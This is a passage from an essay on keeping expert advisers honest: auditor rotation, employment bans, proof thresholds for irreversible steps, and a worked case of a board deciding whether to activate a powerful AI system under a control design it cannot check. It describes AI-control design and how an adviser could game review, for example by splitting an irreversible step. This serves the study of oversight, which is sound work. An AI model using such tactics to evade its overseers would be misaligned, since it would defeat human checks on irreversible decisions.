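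Rotation also wastes expertise. During the 2002 reforms, three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to rotate their auditors, but Congress did not adopt the requirement. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year, because auditors need time to learn a client's books. A reviewer who takes two years to understand an enhanced adviser's work would spend half of a four-year term learning, but only a quarter of an eight-year term.

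A new reviewer will probably depend on the adviser to explain things while she is learning. Frequent rotation could therefore weaken reviewers' personal loyalty to the adviser but make them rely more on the adviser's account of the subject. Staggered terms would help, because experienced reviewers could teach new ones. But a New York Fed supervisor reported seeing capture set in within three weeks. If that is right, even staggered terms would not allow rotation fast enough to prevent every kind of capture.

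Banning reviewers from later working for the adviser's institute addresses a different motive, the hope of a future job. The Gujarat trial did not test employment bans, but it supports the general idea, since auditors reported more violations once their future income no longer depended on pleasing factories. An enhanced reviewer might find that such a ban ruled out almost every job in her field, and few people would accept that without compensation. Paying her salary during a two-year ban after four years of service would increase the body's total spending on her by half.

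### Demanding more proof for irreversible steps

The body can also decide in advance how sure it must be before it accepts a plan. Suppose that an unsound plan does *h* times as much harm as a sound one does good, and that refusing does neither harm nor good. Accepting is then worthwhile only if the probability that the plan is sound exceeds

*h* / (*h* + 1).

If an unsound plan would do three times as much harm as a sound one would do good, the body should be more than 75 per cent sure that a plan is sound before approving it. If the harm would be a hundred times as great as the good, as it might be with an irreversible mistake, the body should be more than 99 per cent sure.

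A persuasive adviser cannot change a standard that the body fixed before she spoke, but she can still persuade members that her plan meets it. The body can make this harder by defining the standard by things it can observe. It might require that a smaller version of the plan has worked, that reviewers she did not choose have approved the plan, and that somebody has successfully rehearsed switching the system off. It should also apply the standard to the whole plan, because an adviser could divide one irreversible step into ten that each look reversible.

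In Gujarat, reserving the strongest action for the clearest cases had a drawback. The regulator closed or disconnected factories, or threatened to, in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. More honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up but had little effect on the rest, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A decision body that demanded near-certainty before acting on a warning would similarly leave many real but smaller dangers unaddressed.

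Requiring written reasons can stop a body from quietly lowering its standard. Under India's 2025 rules, if a government officer's findings differ from the auditor's, the officer's take precedence, but the reason for preferring them must be recorded. An environmental researcher quoted in Down To Earth worries that audit findings rarely become public. A decision body could publish its reasons whenever it accepted a plan against a reviewer's advice. The reviewer would have to file her findings before anyone discussed them with her. Otherwise, a manager could get the disagreement removed before it reached the record, as Carmen Segarra's manager tried to do at the New York Fed.

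### A plan that nobody can check

Suppose the board of a research institute must decide whether to switch on a powerful AI system. An enhanced adviser says her design will keep it under control. Nobody on the board or its staff can follow her central argument, and if she is wrong, nobody will be able to switch the system off.

Withholding her name would achieve nothing, because only she could have written the plan. A limit on length would give the board a readable summary of an argument it still could not check. Her forecasting record might show that she understood the systems tested so far, but not what she wanted. The staff could confirm that the tests had taken place and that the figures added up. A second enhanced person, chosen by lot and paid by the board, could provide some evidence about the argument, though less if the two had learned from each other. The board could still apply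 the standard of proof, because it can refuse a plan without understanding it.

Whether the board should refuse the design depends on what would happen if it did. Suppose that, after all these checks, the board thinks the design is 90 per cent likely to be sound. A sound design would remove the danger from AI altogether, and an unsound one would cause a disaster. If the board refuses, there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody else's system causes a disaster. If 100 boards faced this choice, there would be 10 disasters if they all accepted and 30 if they all refused. A rule that demanded 99 per cent certainty would make them all refuse, causing 20 more disasters. If the danger after refusing were only 5 per cent, the same rule would prevent five.

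The estimate of the danger from refusing thus matters as much as the estimate of the plan's soundness, and an adviser who wants her plan accepted has a reason to exaggerate the danger. The board would do better to get this estimate from other people before it knows what she will recommend. Unenhanced experts could contribute more to this estimate than to the assessment of the design itself, since the danger depends partly on what rival developers are building and whether governments will stop them.

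The board could also wait. Suppose a year's delay carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster, and further study would identify seven in ten unsound designs without flagging any sound ones. If the board refuses the flagged designs and accepts the rest, its total risk falls from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the study identifies none of the unsound designs, waiting raises the risk to about 12 per cent. Delay is worthwhile only if the board can use it to learn something, for instance by finding another person who can follow the argument and has no stake in the answer.
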